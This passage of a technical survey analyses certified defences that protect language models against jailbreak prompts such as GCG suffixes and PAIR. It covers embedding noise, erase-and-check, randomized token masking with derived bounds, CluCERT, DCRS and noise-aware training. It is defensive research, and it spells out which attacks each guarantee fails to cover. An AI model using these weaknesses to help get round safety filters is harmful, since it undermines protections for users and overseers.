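RESTA makes ten noisy copies of the user's message and leaves the system prompt and formatting unchanged. The model proposes a next token for each copy. The most common proposal becomes the next token of the answer, and RESTA adds it to all ten copies without noise. After 20 tokens, RESTA stops adding noise and voting, and the model continues from the original prompt and those 20 tokens. This can work because an answer that starts as a refusal tends to continue as one.

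Voting on tokens removes the need for a judge and saves computation. An answer of 150 tokens requires 10 × 20 + 130 = 330 token predictions, whereas ten full answers would require 1,500. However, RESTA needs access to the embeddings, so a developer can't add it to a model that accepts only text.

Hase and colleagues compared four kinds of Gaussian noise:

- Isotropic noise moves the embedding in all directions.
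- Hard directional noise only stretches or shrinks it along its own direction.
- Soft directional noise varies each coordinate in proportion to its size.
- Orthogonal noise moves the embedding only at right angles to its own direction.

RESTA's developers suspected that much of a word's meaning lies in the direction of its embedding. With hard directional noise at σ = 0.8, RESTA cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 9%, while the score for harmless answers fell from 61.5% to 57.7%. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to 7%, but its score for harmless answers was only 27.8%. RESTA caused a larger drop on a separate test of exact instruction-following, where accuracy fell from 47% to 31.4%.

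RESTA reduced PAIR's success rate from 84.1% to 50% at σ = 0.4 and to 30.4% at σ = 1.0. The published summary uses different kinds of noise for different attacks, including soft directional noise against an attack based on random search. Anyone deploying the defense would have to choose one kind before knowing which attack it will face.

Hase and colleagues offer no certificate and describe their results as an initial proof of concept. The directional noise that worked best in several of their tests is unsuitable for the standard proof. Hard directional noise keeps each embedding on a line through the origin. If two tokens point in different directions, their lines meet only at the origin, so their noisy copies practically never coincide. Orthogonal noise has the same problem, because it confines each token to its own flat surface. Soft directional noise can produce overlapping copies, but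 the shape of its distribution depends on the token, so the formula of Cohen and colleagues doesn't apply.

The formula does apply to isotropic noise, but the radius would be small. In the GCG tests, isotropic noise had its full effect at a σ of about 0.04. Even if one label won by 99% to 1%, that σ would give a radius of only about 0.09. RESTA also takes 20 votes in succession and then returns to the unprotected prompt, so a bound on a single vote would not cover the whole answer. A developer could instead combine embedding noise with hidden tokens.

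### Deleting every possible suffix

If the attacker can only add text, the defender can try every possible deletion instead of sampling at random. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in erase-and-check, which refuses a prompt if a safety filter flags the prompt or any version of it with up to d tokens erased from the end.

Because one of these versions is the request without its suffix, erase-and-check detects attacked requests at least as often as the filter detects the originals, so the developer only has to measure the filter on ordinary harmful requests. A filter based on Llama-2 detected 92% of 520 such requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test requests. With a deterministic filter, the developer does not have to allow for sampling error.

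The guarantee depends on refusing a request if the filter flags even one of its shortened versions. Kumar and colleagues also analysed a majority vote over the same versions, and proved that it could never certify a suffix longer than d/2 tokens. Nor can it certify one longer than s − 1 tokens, where s is the number of versions of the original request that the filter flags. With d = 20 and four flagged versions, the limit is three tokens. A majority is hard to obtain because many shortened versions of a harmful request no longer look harmful.

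Kumar and colleagues extended the method to text inserted elsewhere in the prompt. To find a single inserted block, the system erases each run of up to d neighbouring tokens in turn. To find tokens scattered through the prompt, it erases each subset of up to d tokens in turn. For a 40-token prompt with d = 20, the suffix method needs 21 checks, the block method 611 and the scattered method about 619 billion. Even with d limited to six and the fast DistilBERT filter, they measured 28 seconds per prompt for the scattered method.

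The extra checks caused few false alarms in the suffix tests, where both filters passed at least 97% of harmless prompts. Llama-2's accuracy fell faster when the system searched for inserted blocks, while DistilBERT's stayed above 98%. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts, and they think this is probably why it did better. The same training could help models given prompts with hidden tokens.

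These tests probably underestimate the number of false refusals in practice. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and the published examples cover subjects far from anything harmful, such as Marie Curie and solar energy. The prompts also averaged only about 14 tokens, so raising the limit from 10 to 30 added few new versions to check. In tests by Ji and colleagues, erase-and-check sharply reduced the quality of Vicuna's answers, which they attribute to the method's high rate of false alarms.

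Checking only some of the deletions saves time but gives up the guarantee. In one test, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions detected more than 90% of GCG attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, although the sample often didn't include the version without the suffix. Random deletion can still support a proof if the system estimates a vote over many samples. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Huang and others that uses random deletion to certify malware detectors against insertions, deletions and substitutions.

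Erase-and-check doesn't cover substitutions. If the attacker writes "b0mb" for "bomb", no deletion restores the original word, so the system refuses only if the filter recognises the new spelling. The table shows which edits each kind of noise addresses and whether it has a bound that assumes nothing about how attacks behave.

| Noise | Edits it can address | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| Character swaps | A few changed characters; GCG suffixes in tests | Yes, for changed characters and a smoothed detector |
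| Character insertions and patches | GCG suffixes in tests | None from Robey and colleagues |
| Hidden tokens | Token substitutions | Yes |
| Randomly replaced tokens | Token substitutions | Yes |
| Randomly deleted tokens | Insertions, deletions and substitutions | Yes, demonstrated for malware detectors |
| Rewriting by a language model | Suffixes and some fluent jailbreaks in tests | No, unless the system hides random tokens first |
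| Isotropic noise on embeddings | Small shifts of the embeddings | Yes, for a vote between fixed labels, but not for RESTA |
| Directional or orthogonal noise on embeddings | Suffixes and some fluent jailbreaks in tests | None from Hase and colleagues |
| Erasing every ending up to d tokens | Suffixes of up to d tokens | Yes, if the filter flags the original request |
| Erasing every block of up to d tokens | One inserted block | Yes, on the same condition |
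| Erasing every subset of up to d tokens | Scattered insertions | Yes, on the same condition, but practical only for small d |

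## Deriving how many edited tokens the defence can withstand

When a defence hides randomly chosen tokens, the developer can calculate exactly how often it hides all of an attacker's edits. That frequency limits how far the edits can move the vote. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved this bound for images with randomly removed pixels. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied it to text with RanMASK, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. The proof only involves counting, so it doesn't need Gaussian noise, which Cheng and colleagues call ill-defined for tokens.

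### Counting the copies that hide every edit

Suppose each copy of "Tell me how to make a bomb" shows three of the seven words, which gives 35 possible copies. If the attacker changes "make" to "build", the 20 copies that hide that word stay the same. The other 15 show "build", and the model could respond to those in any way.

Suppose the model refused 33 of the 35 original copies. In the worst case, it refused all 15 copies that showed "make" and would comply with all 15 that show "build". That leaves 18 refusals, which is just over half, so a majority vote still refuses the prompt. If the model had refused only 32 copies, as few as 17 refusals might remain and the proof would fail.

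In general, let the attacker be able to edit n tokens, let each copy show s of them, and let r be the number actually edited. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(n, s) possible copies, and C(n − r, s) of them show no edited token. The clean-copy probability is therefore

ρ = C(n − r, s) / C(n, s).

The same number can be written as a product of r fractions:

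ρ = (n − s)/n × (n − s − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − s − r + 1)/(n − r + 1).

The first fraction is the chance that a copy hides the first edited token. Each later fraction is the chance that it also hides the next one.

Let x be the original request and x′ the edited one. The refusal probability of the original has two parts:

p(x) = A + B.

A is the probability that a copy shows none of the edited positions and the model refuses it, and B is the probability that a copy shows at least one of them and the model refuses it. For the edited prompt, A is the same, because the model receives identical text. Only the second part can change, to some new value B′:

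p(x′) = A + B′ = p(x) − B + B′.

B can't be larger than 1 − ρ, the probability of showing an edited position at all, and B′ can't be negative. It follows that

p(x′) ≥ p(x) − (1 − ρ).

If the right-hand side is above the voting threshold τ, the system still refuses the edited prompt. This holds for any r positions and any replacement tokens, because ρ depends only on how many tokens the attacker edits. It also holds if the attacker edits fewer than r tokens, since ρ is then larger.

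The proof requires that the defence choose the positions without looking at the text and that the finished copy depend only on the visible tokens. In practice, the developer has to replace p with a cautious estimate from samples, which can only weaken the guarantee.

The seven-word example also shows how demanding the bound is. Ten of the 35 copies contain neither "make" nor "bomb", and one of them reads only "Tell me how". A detector that needs at least one of those words can flag at most 25 copies, and a single edit could reduce that number to ten.

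### How few tokens the model may see

A longer prompt gives the detector more information. The table shows the lowest possible refusal probability after each number of edits, for a 40-token request with an initial refusal probability of 0.99.

| Edited tokens | ρ with 10 tokens shown | Guaranteed refusals | ρ with 20 tokens shown | Guaranteed refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 74.0% | 0.500 | 49.0% |
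| 2 | 0.558 | 54.8% | 0.244 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 0.411 | 40.1% | 0.115 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 0.300 | 29.0% | 0.053 | 4.3% |

When each copy shows ten tokens, a majority vote can be certified against two edited tokens but not three. When each copy shows 20, it can't be certified against even one, although the detector is right on 99% of the copies. If the system instead refuses whenever more than 10% of copies are flagged, it can be certified against three edits with 20 tokens shown.

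Since p can't exceed 1, the guaranteed share can't exceed ρ. A majority vote therefore needs ρ above one half, however good the detector is. For long prompts, ρ is close to (1 − s/n)^r, so keeping ρ above a threshold τ requires the share of tokens shown, s/n, to be below 1 − τ^(1/r). The next table gives this limit for three thresholds, including the very low one that Chen and colleagues used.

| Edited tokens | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.000046 |
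|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 29% | 68% | 99% |
| 3 | 21% | 54% | 96% |
| 5 | 13% | 37% | 86% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 21% | 63% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 11% | 39% |

These limits apply to a perfect detector and are slightly stricter for short prompts. To certify five edits to a 40-token prompt by majority vote, a copy can show four tokens but not five. For 20 edits to a 200-token prompt, a copy can show up to six.

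Showing fewer tokens raises ρ but usually lowers p. To certify the 40-token request against two edits by majority vote, the detector must flag more than 94% of copies if each shows ten tokens, or more than 69% if each shows four. A developer would have to measure p at several values of s to learn which requirement is easier to meet.

Images can lose far more of their content than requests can. On MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi showed the classifier only 45 pixels per copy, or 5.7%. The smoothed classifier still classified about 97% of the digits correctly, and at least half of the images had certificates covering changes to any eight pixels. With 45 pixels visible, the formula limits the certificate to 11 pixels, even for a perfect classifier. When the copies showed only five pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%.

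Some text tasks also tolerate heavy noise. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the articles in AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, against changes to any five words. For SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the figure was two words. *MaskPure* (2024), which compares a related defence with RanMASK, lists the five-word result at a masking rate of 90%, with 91.1% accuracy. The one word in ten left unmasked is often enough to tell sport from business, but it is much less likely to show whether someone is asking how to make a bomb or how to report one.

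The limit on the share of words shown also gives a quick check on published radii. *MaskPure* lists a median radius of one word for RanMASK at a masking rate of 40%. At that rate, a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, so no worst-case proof for a majority vote could cover even one changed word.

Long suffixes are harder still. Suppose the developer adds 20 dummy tokens to a 20-token request to represent a possible suffix, and the attacker may replace all 20 dummies. A copy is safe from the attack if it shows only tokens from the request. But a copy is just as likely to show only dummy tokens, and a sensible detector won't flag those. So p can't exceed 1 − ρ, and the guaranteed share of refusals is zero. If the defence hides tokens evenly across the whole prompt, the same happens for any suffix at least as long as the request, whatever the threshold.

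### The worst model that fits the measurements

Chen and colleagues derive bounds for other kinds of noise by solving a knapsack problem. The usual knapsack problem is to choose which items to pack in a bag of limited capacity to get the most value. Here, each item is a noisy text that the defence might produce. Its weight is the probability of producing it from the original request, and its value is the probability of producing it from the edited prompt.

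The developer has measured only p, so the proof must allow for any detector that flags copies of the original with that probability. The worst such detector flags texts that are common before the attack and rare after it. To find it, the method sorts all the texts by the ratio

probability from the edited prompt / probability from the original.

It then adds texts to the bag in order, starting with the lowest ratio, until their total weight equals p. If the last text doesn't fit whole, the method takes a fraction of it. The total value of the bag is the lowest refusal probability the attacker could achieve. The same procedure gives Cohen and colleagues' formula for images when the noise is Gaussian.

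For hidden tokens, Chen and colleagues hide each token independently with probability β, so the number shown varies from copy to copy. If the attacker edits d tokens, the defence hides all of them with probability β^d. These copies have a ratio of 1, because they are equally likely before and after the attack. All the other copies of the original have a ratio of 0, because they show a token that the edited prompt no longer contains. The worst detector fills its bag with those first, and their total weight is 1 − β^d. The lowest possible refusal probability is therefore

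p − (1 − β^d),

or zero if this is negative. It is the earlier bound with ρ = β^d. With β = 0.25, p = 0.9 and one edit, the worst detector flags all the copies that show the original word, which have a weight of 0.75. It takes only the remaining 0.15 from the copies that survive the attack, so the guarantee is 15%.

Random replacement produces more than two ratios, because the noise can put the original token back by chance. A vocabulary of four tokens makes this easy to see. Suppose the noise replaces each token with probability 0.3 and chooses equally among the other three. For a single edited position, the possibilities are:

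| Token at the edited position | Probability from the original | Probability from the edited prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 |
| Either of the two unrelated tokens | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The attacker's token | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

If p is 0.9, the worst detector flags the copies in the first two rows. Their total probability after the attack is 0.1 + 0.2, so the guarantee is 30%. Hiding tokens at the same rate would guarantee only 0.9 − 0.7, or 20%.

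Chen and colleagues prove that replacement always does at least as well as hiding for the same p, τ and β, as long as β is at most 1 − 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Above that rate, the noise would make the original token less likely than any other single token. The condition also follows from treating replacement as a form of hiding. Replacing a token with a different one at rate β is the same as hiding it at the higher rate βV/(V − 1), which can't exceed 1, and filling the gap from the whole vocabulary. In the small example, the higher rate is 0.4, which gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 again.

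The advantage almost disappears with a real vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and the same rate, the noise restores the original token about once in 107,000 copies. Replacement may also lower p, since a false word is more misleading than a gap. Levine and Feizi compared hiding pixels with a method from the same period that used random noise. Hiding gave a median radius of eight pixels on MNIST, compared with four for random noise, and 16 compared with one on ImageNet. These results don't contradict the theorem, which compares the two kinds of noise at equal p.

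When p is exactly 1, the detector flags every possible randomly altered copy of a request, and the theorem certifies that request against any number of substitutions. But random replacement can turn a prompt into any other prompt of the same length, although usually with a tiny probability, so the system would refuse every prompt of that length.

### What "tight" means here

Chen and colleagues describe their bound as tight when only p is known about the detector. The knapsack calculation constructs a hypothetical detector that has the measured p and falls exactly to the bound after the attack. Any stronger bound would be false for that detector, so more computation or a cleverer derivation can't produce one.

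The real detector may do much better, because the imaginary one behaves strangely. When tokens are hidden, the imaginary detector can flag every copy that shows the word "make" and none that shows "build", whatever the other words are. But the harm in a request often depends on a couple of words, and an attacker will choose those words to edit. Determining how far a particular detector is from the worst case requires more information about it.

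Many detectors answer only yes or no, but the calculation above allows the worst-case detector to flag a fraction of a text. Chen and colleagues show how to exclude these fractions, which can tighten the bound. The computation may grow exponentially, and they didn't use it in their reported certificates. The gain is likely to be small for prompts of normal length. A 40-token prompt with ten tokens shown has about 848 million equally likely copies, so a fraction of one copy hardly matters.

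They suggest it would be better to measure the detector on several related prompts and require the worst-case detector to match all of those results. This would rule out many of the stranger possible detectors. The calculation would then be a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but it might have too many variables to solve without further shortcuts.

### The radii that Chen and colleagues obtained

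For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues certified detectors built from four language models on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The noise altered each token or character with probability 0.1, and a request counted as refused if the detector flagged more than 46 in a million of its noisy copies. The table gives the average number of edits certified.

| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
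|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Replaced tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Replaced characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

The best token result was 2.02 edits, for GPT-4o with random replacement, which is close to the researchers' estimated ceiling of 2.12 for a correct detector. Replacing tokens worked slightly better than hiding them for two detectors and worse for the other two, which suggests that some detectors handled gaps better than false words.

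The formula shows that these results depend heavily on nearly unanimous verdicts. With β = 0.1, the defence hides both of two edited tokens in only 1% of copies, so certifying two edits requires the detector to flag more than 99.0046% of the noisy copies of the original request. Three edits require more than 99.9046%, and four require more than 99.9946%. Five edits cannot be certified, because the defence would hide all five in only ten copies per million, which is below the threshold of 46.

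The same calculation explains why raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the radii to zero. At this noise level, a single edited token stays hidden in only 10% of copies, so even a perfect detector could not guarantee that more than 10% of copies would be flagged after one edit.

Noise can also hide the words that make a request harmful. If a request has K essential tokens and the defence hides them all, an accurate detector should no longer flag the copy. Chen and colleagues conclude that p can't exceed 1 − β^K for such a detector. Putting this into the formula for hidden tokens leaves a guarantee of at most

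β^d − β^K.

This reaches zero when d equals K, so an accurate detector cannot be certified against as many edits as the request has essential tokens. For long requests, the threshold becomes the tighter limit. With each request repeated five times, the average radius for Llama-3-8B with hidden tokens was 3.88 at β = 0.1 and 6.84 at β = 0.25, far below the ceiling of 14.6 set by meaning. The formula allows at most four and seven edits at those noise levels, respectively, so a better detector could barely have raised the averages.

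On single requests, the stronger noise gave a smaller average radius, 1.44 against 1.82. A developer who protects prompts of very different lengths may therefore need more than one noise setting. Choosing the setting by prompt length would not affect a proof that covers only substitutions, because substitutions don't change the length.

The larger figures come from the suffix experiment, which keeps the first ten tokens of the request fixed. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B and the largest radius the formula allows for hidden tokens.

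| Noise level β | Highest possible for hidden tokens | Hidden tokens | Replaced tokens | Replaced characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 2.93 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 | 6.41 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 | 11.47 | 7.13 |

These averages count substitutions, not suffix length. They are probably so close to the maximum because the ten fixed tokens often contain most of a short harmful request. Those tokens appear in every copy the detector receives, and the attacker isn't allowed to change them.

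If β is 1, the noise destroys everything after the tenth token, so an attacker's edits there can't change the detector's verdict and the certified radius is infinite. But the detector also can't take into account anything later in the message that makes the request harmless, so the system makes the same decision for every message with the same first ten tokens.

### CluCERT's attempt to certify more edits

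The counting bound assumes that the attacker can turn every copy that shows an edited token from a refusal into an acceptance. Some of those copies may already have been accepted, so the attacker can't flip them. In the earlier notation, the defender loses at most B, which may be smaller than 1 − ρ. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to use this difference in *CluCERT*, a method for certifying language models against word substitutions.

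CluCERT prepares its copies in several steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and CluCERT keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked words.
2. CluCERT hides some of the remaining text at random and fills the gaps with similar words from a dictionary of synonyms and other word lists.
3. It converts each altered text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar texts together and discards all but the largest group.
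4. The model classifies the texts in that group, and CluCERT takes a majority vote.

For a choice between two labels, the certificate requires

p − γ(1 − ρ) > 0.5.

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and represents how often an edit changes the model's decision on a copy where the edit is visible. Setting γ = 1 gives the original bound. The formal proof defines γ as the worst value over all prompts, edits and choices of visible words. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, γ equals 1 whenever any edit can change its decision on even one copy, and the theorem then certifies no more than the original bound.

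To obtain larger radii, Wang and colleagues set γ approximately equal to p, assuming that the model's decision on a copy of the original is roughly independent of whether the copy shows an edited position. This might be reasonable for edits at random positions, but an attacker who knows which words matter will edit those, and the copies that show them are the ones most likely to have produced the right decision.

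The approximation can certify a refusal that an attacker can overturn. Suppose each copy shows seven of 20 words, and the detector flags 80% of the copies. The attacker changes one word, which is visible in 35% of the copies. The approximate bound is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.52, so it certifies the refusal. But if the word was "bomb" and the detector had flagged every copy that showed it, replacing it with a harmless word may leave only 45% of the copies flagged, and the system would then accept the prompt. The original bound is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, so it does not certify the refusal.

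The synonyms cause another problem. The proof relies on the fact that when the defence hides all the edited words, a copy of the original prompt is identical to a copy of the edited one. This works if a repair model receives only the remaining words, but CluCERT looks up synonyms of the hidden words themselves. If the attacker changes "bomb" to "cake", a copy of the original might contain "explosive" where a copy of the edited prompt contains "pastry", so the edit affects the copy even though the edited word is hidden.

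Choosing the important words with a language model also changes what the radius counts. Wang and colleagues calculate it for the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full prompt. One edit to the prompt could make the ranking model keep different words, and so change several words of the shortened text. The grouping step has a similar weakness, because an edit could change which group is largest. Their second theorem shows that a larger majority increases the radius, but it assumes that grouping enlarges the majority.

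The reported radii are therefore estimates under these assumptions. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and 2,000 examples from each dataset, with 1,000 altered copies of each example. They compared CluCERT with RanMASK and SelfDenoise, which uses a language model to fill in the hidden words. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT without grouping | CluCERT |
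|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

Grouping the texts added about a tenth of a word to the average radius. CluCERT was about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise at processing 1,000 copies, mainly because looking up synonyms doesn't require a language model.

The results on GSM8K are hard to interpret. A radius of one should mean that the system gives the same answer after any single word changes, but changing "three apples" to "five apples" normally changes the correct answer. Either the system would ignore the new number or the certificate is wrong. CluCERT's abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the experiments cover film reviews, news topics and arithmetic, so they don't show how the method would perform on harmful requests.

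### Counting edits and measuring their size

Counting edited tokens treats every substitution as equally serious. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also accounts for how far each edit moves the token's embedding. The method, DCRS, selects a random subset of the tokens for each copy and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its certificate limits both the number of changed tokens and how far their embeddings move.

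The earlier 40-token request illustrates the possible benefit of combining the hidden-token bound with the formula for images. Ten tokens are shown, the refusal probability is 0.99 and the attacker edits three tokens. The hidden-token bound alone guarantees only a 40% refusal rate, which is too low to certify a majority vote. Suppose the defence also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the visible embeddings and still refuses with probability 0.99, and that the three edits move the embeddings by a combined distance of at most σ.

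The edits can't affect the 41% of copies that hide all three edited tokens. In the worst case, all the detector's original mistakes were among the other 59%, of which it would have flagged 98.3%. By the formula for images, a shift of σ can't reduce that rate below about 87%. The overall refusal probability therefore stays above 92%, and refusals remain the majority as long as the shift is below about 3.1σ. This calculation is only an illustration, and the DCRS certificate may give a different value.

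The benefit depends on how σ compares with the distances between real tokens. In tests by Hase and colleagues, a σ of about 0.04 was enough against GCG. At that σ, the three edits in the example could move the embeddings by only about 0.12 in total, and very few actual substitutions may be that small. More noise would cover more of them but make the request harder for the detector to recognise.

DCRS adds dummy tokens to the request and treats a suffix as a replacement for them. The certificate covers any suffix that keeps the total prompt length fixed. Because a suffix could contain any token, the proof must allow for the largest distance between a dummy token's embedding and any other in the vocabulary. If σ is small compared with that distance, the Gaussian noise contributes little and the token count determines the result. Even with the padding, the guarantee doesn't cover insertions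 elsewhere in the request.

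## Training the model to work with noisy input

More noise hides an attacker's edits in more copies, but it also leaves the model less text to judge. Chat models learn to refuse mostly from complete requests, so they can easily misjudge a prompt with missing words. Each misjudged copy lowers p, the refusal probability used to calculate the bound. Training the model on incomplete prompts can raise p.

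In the earlier example of a 40-token request, each copy shows ten tokens and the majority vote decides. If the model refuses 60% of the copies of the unedited request, the developer can't certify even one edit. At 80% the certificate covers one edit, and at 95% it covers two, the most that this noise allows. Training can therefore bring the radius closer to the limit set by the noise, but it doesn't change that limit or provide a guarantee of its own. The developer still has to measure p on the trained model.

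### Hiding tokens through attention

Cheng and colleagues designed noise-augmented alignment tuning (NAAT) for copies that keep the whole template but show only s randomly chosen tokens from the user's message. In the model's attention step, each token gathers information from earlier ones, and a table called the attention mask specifies which tokens each position may use. They hide the other tokens by setting their entire columns in this table to zero, so no later position can use them.

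The remaining tokens keep their original position numbers. If the system hides "make" in "Tell me how to make a bomb", the model still receives "a" as the sixth word, and no unfamiliar symbol fills the gap.

The proof holds only if the mask blocks every route from a hidden token to the decision. To save time, Cheng and colleagues process the template once and reuse the result for all copies. This is safe for the part of the template before the user's message. The result for the part after it, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, depends on the message, so the system must process that part again for each copy. If the system reused results from a pass over the complete prompt, the hidden words could still affect the decision.

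Attention masking solves the problem of positions and symbols, but the model still has to judge a request from fragments. Cheng and colleagues say that standard models give erratic answers and hallucinate when, for example, only half the tokens remain. NAAT trains the model on such fragments. For each prompt, the procedure draws a random share of tokens to show, selects that many at random, and trains the model to give the right safety decision for the original prompt. In the notation used here, it minimises

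L(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Eₛ Eₓ̃ [−log P_θ(y | x̃)].

- θ stands for the model's adjustable weights.
- x is a complete prompt and y is its correct safety label or refusal.
- s is the number of tokens shown, drawn evenly from a range.
- x̃ is one copy of x with s tokens visible.
- P_θ(y | x̃) is the probability that the model gives to the correct decision after reading only that copy.
- Each E takes an average, over the prompts, the values of s and the possible copies.

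The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is about 0.11 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. A low average penalty also limits the number of wrong votes. With two labels, the model picks the wrong one only if it gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, and the penalty is then at least 0.69. If the average penalty for a certain s is 0.05, the model therefore gets at most about 7% of those copies wrong. This limit applies to the prompts used to compute the average, and new prompts may be harder.

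Drawing s from a range lets the developer train one model and then compare several noise levels, but part of the training covers levels that the finished defence won't use. A developer who has already chosen ten visible tokens could train mainly on copies with ten, though that model might do worse at other levels.

### The training data and the missing comparison

Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with about eight billion weights. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices beside them. The rank of these matrices, which determines their size, was 64. Training made three passes through the data, with 128 prompts per step. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was set to rise to 0.0002 over the first 100 steps and then decline.

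These settings don't fit the only training data the paper names, which is 80% of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. Those 416 prompts would give three to four steps per epoch and nine to 12 steps in total, so training would have ended before the learning rate reached an eighth of its planned peak. Either the researchers used much more data than they name, or at least one of the printed settings is wrong.

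AdvBench also contains no harmless requests. If every example is labelled "refuse", the model can reach a perfect score by refusing everything. Its refusal probability would then be 1 for all prompts, including harmless ones, and the certificates would look excellent. Cheng and colleagues describe a set of prompts labelled by whether they are safe, which suggests that it included harmless ones, but they don't name a source for those. They check harmless use with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions unlike everyday requests such as "Tell me how to bake a cake". A model trained to recognise fragments of bomb requests might well refuse that request.

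The cake request also shows a limit of training. It shares five of its seven words with the bomb request, in the same positions. As before, ten of the 35 three-word copies of the bomb request show neither "make" nor "bomb", and the cake request produces the same ten copies. During training, the model would see "Tell me how" labeled "refuse" in one case and "comply" in the other. Training can't teach the model to tell identical texts apart, so the model can at best learn how often such a fragment comes from a harmful request.

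If the training data makes the model refuse all ten shared copies, p rises for the bomb request, but the model also refuses 29% of the copies of the cake request. A majority vote would still let the cake request through, but the system would refuse it under the threshold of 46 in a million that Chen and colleagues used. A developer who plans to use a low threshold therefore needs many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the training data, and has to accept a lower p.

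To isolate the effect of NAAT, a developer would run the original and tuned models on the same masked prompts and compare their refusal probabilities. Running both on complete prompts would show whether the tuning had damaged ordinary behaviour. Cheng and colleagues report neither comparison. They test the original model without noise and the tuned model with noise at several levels, and conclude that the results confirm NAAT's value. But the tuned system differs from the original in both training and voting, so their attack results can't show how much each contributed.

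### What training did for image classifiers

Work on images does include this comparison. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on photographs with added Gaussian noise. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier without such training. They also tested placing a second network in front of it to remove the noise, which avoids retraining the classifier. The table gives the share of images with a correct, certified label at radius 0.5. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories.

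| Base classifier | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 52% | 45% |
| Ordinary training | 4% | 3% |
| Ordinary training plus denoiser, classifier's weights unavailable | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary training plus denoiser, classifier's weights available | 33% | 41% |

Every row used the same formula for the radius, so nearly all of the difference comes from how well each system handled noise. With voting over noisy copies, the ordinary ImageNet classifier labelled only 12% of unattacked photographs correctly, compared with 70% for the one trained on noise. (The 52% is slightly higher than the 49% in Cohen and colleagues' own paper.)

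Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. They tried training the denoisers either to restore the original pixels as closely as possible or to produce an image that the classifier would label the same as the original. The second goal gave better certificates for the CIFAR-10 classifier whose weights they could use. When they had no access to a classifier's weights, they trained the denoisers on substitute classifiers, and the denoisers still worked with the real classifier.

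The denoiser only has to remove random noise whose strength the defender chose, which is a far more predictable problem than removing the attack. The proof covers the attacker's changes to the input. The same is true for text, where NAAT only has to teach the model to recognise harmful requests with random words missing, and doesn't have to teach it about attacks such as GCG or PAIR.

Later work on images removed the noise with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that running these steps is slow and accumulates errors, so the result may differ considerably from the clean image. Other researchers therefore proposed removing the noise in a single step.

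### Letting the model fill in its own gaps

A language model can already fill in missing words, so it may not need a separately trained denoiser. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, used this idea in SelfDenoise, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared with CluCERT. SelfDenoise replaces random words with a mask symbol, asks the model to fill them in so that the sentence is fluent and keeps its meaning, and then has the same model perform the task on the completed sentence. If more than 60% of the words are masked, SelfDenoise removes the symbols instead of having the model replace them, because the model's guesses would differ too much from the original.

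Filling the gaps in masked text helped on ordinary classification. The tests used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and compared SelfDenoise, which fills the gaps first, with RanMASK, which gives the model the masked text directly. On unattacked film reviews, Alpaca's accuracy was 84% with RanMASK and 90% with SelfDenoise. Under an attack that misspells words, it was 52.5% with RanMASK and 64.5% with SelfDenoise on the reviews, and 58% and 70% on news articles. SelfDenoise also certified more examples than RanMASK at every radius tested on both datasets.

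To test the defences against jailbreaks, Ji and colleagues measured how often the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna recognised and refused harmful requests. They reused GCG and PAIR prompts that had already succeeded against the undefended model, and also ran PAIR directly against each defended system. The table gives the refusal rates with 15% or 30% of the text altered. SmoothLLM swapped characters, while the other two defences hid words.

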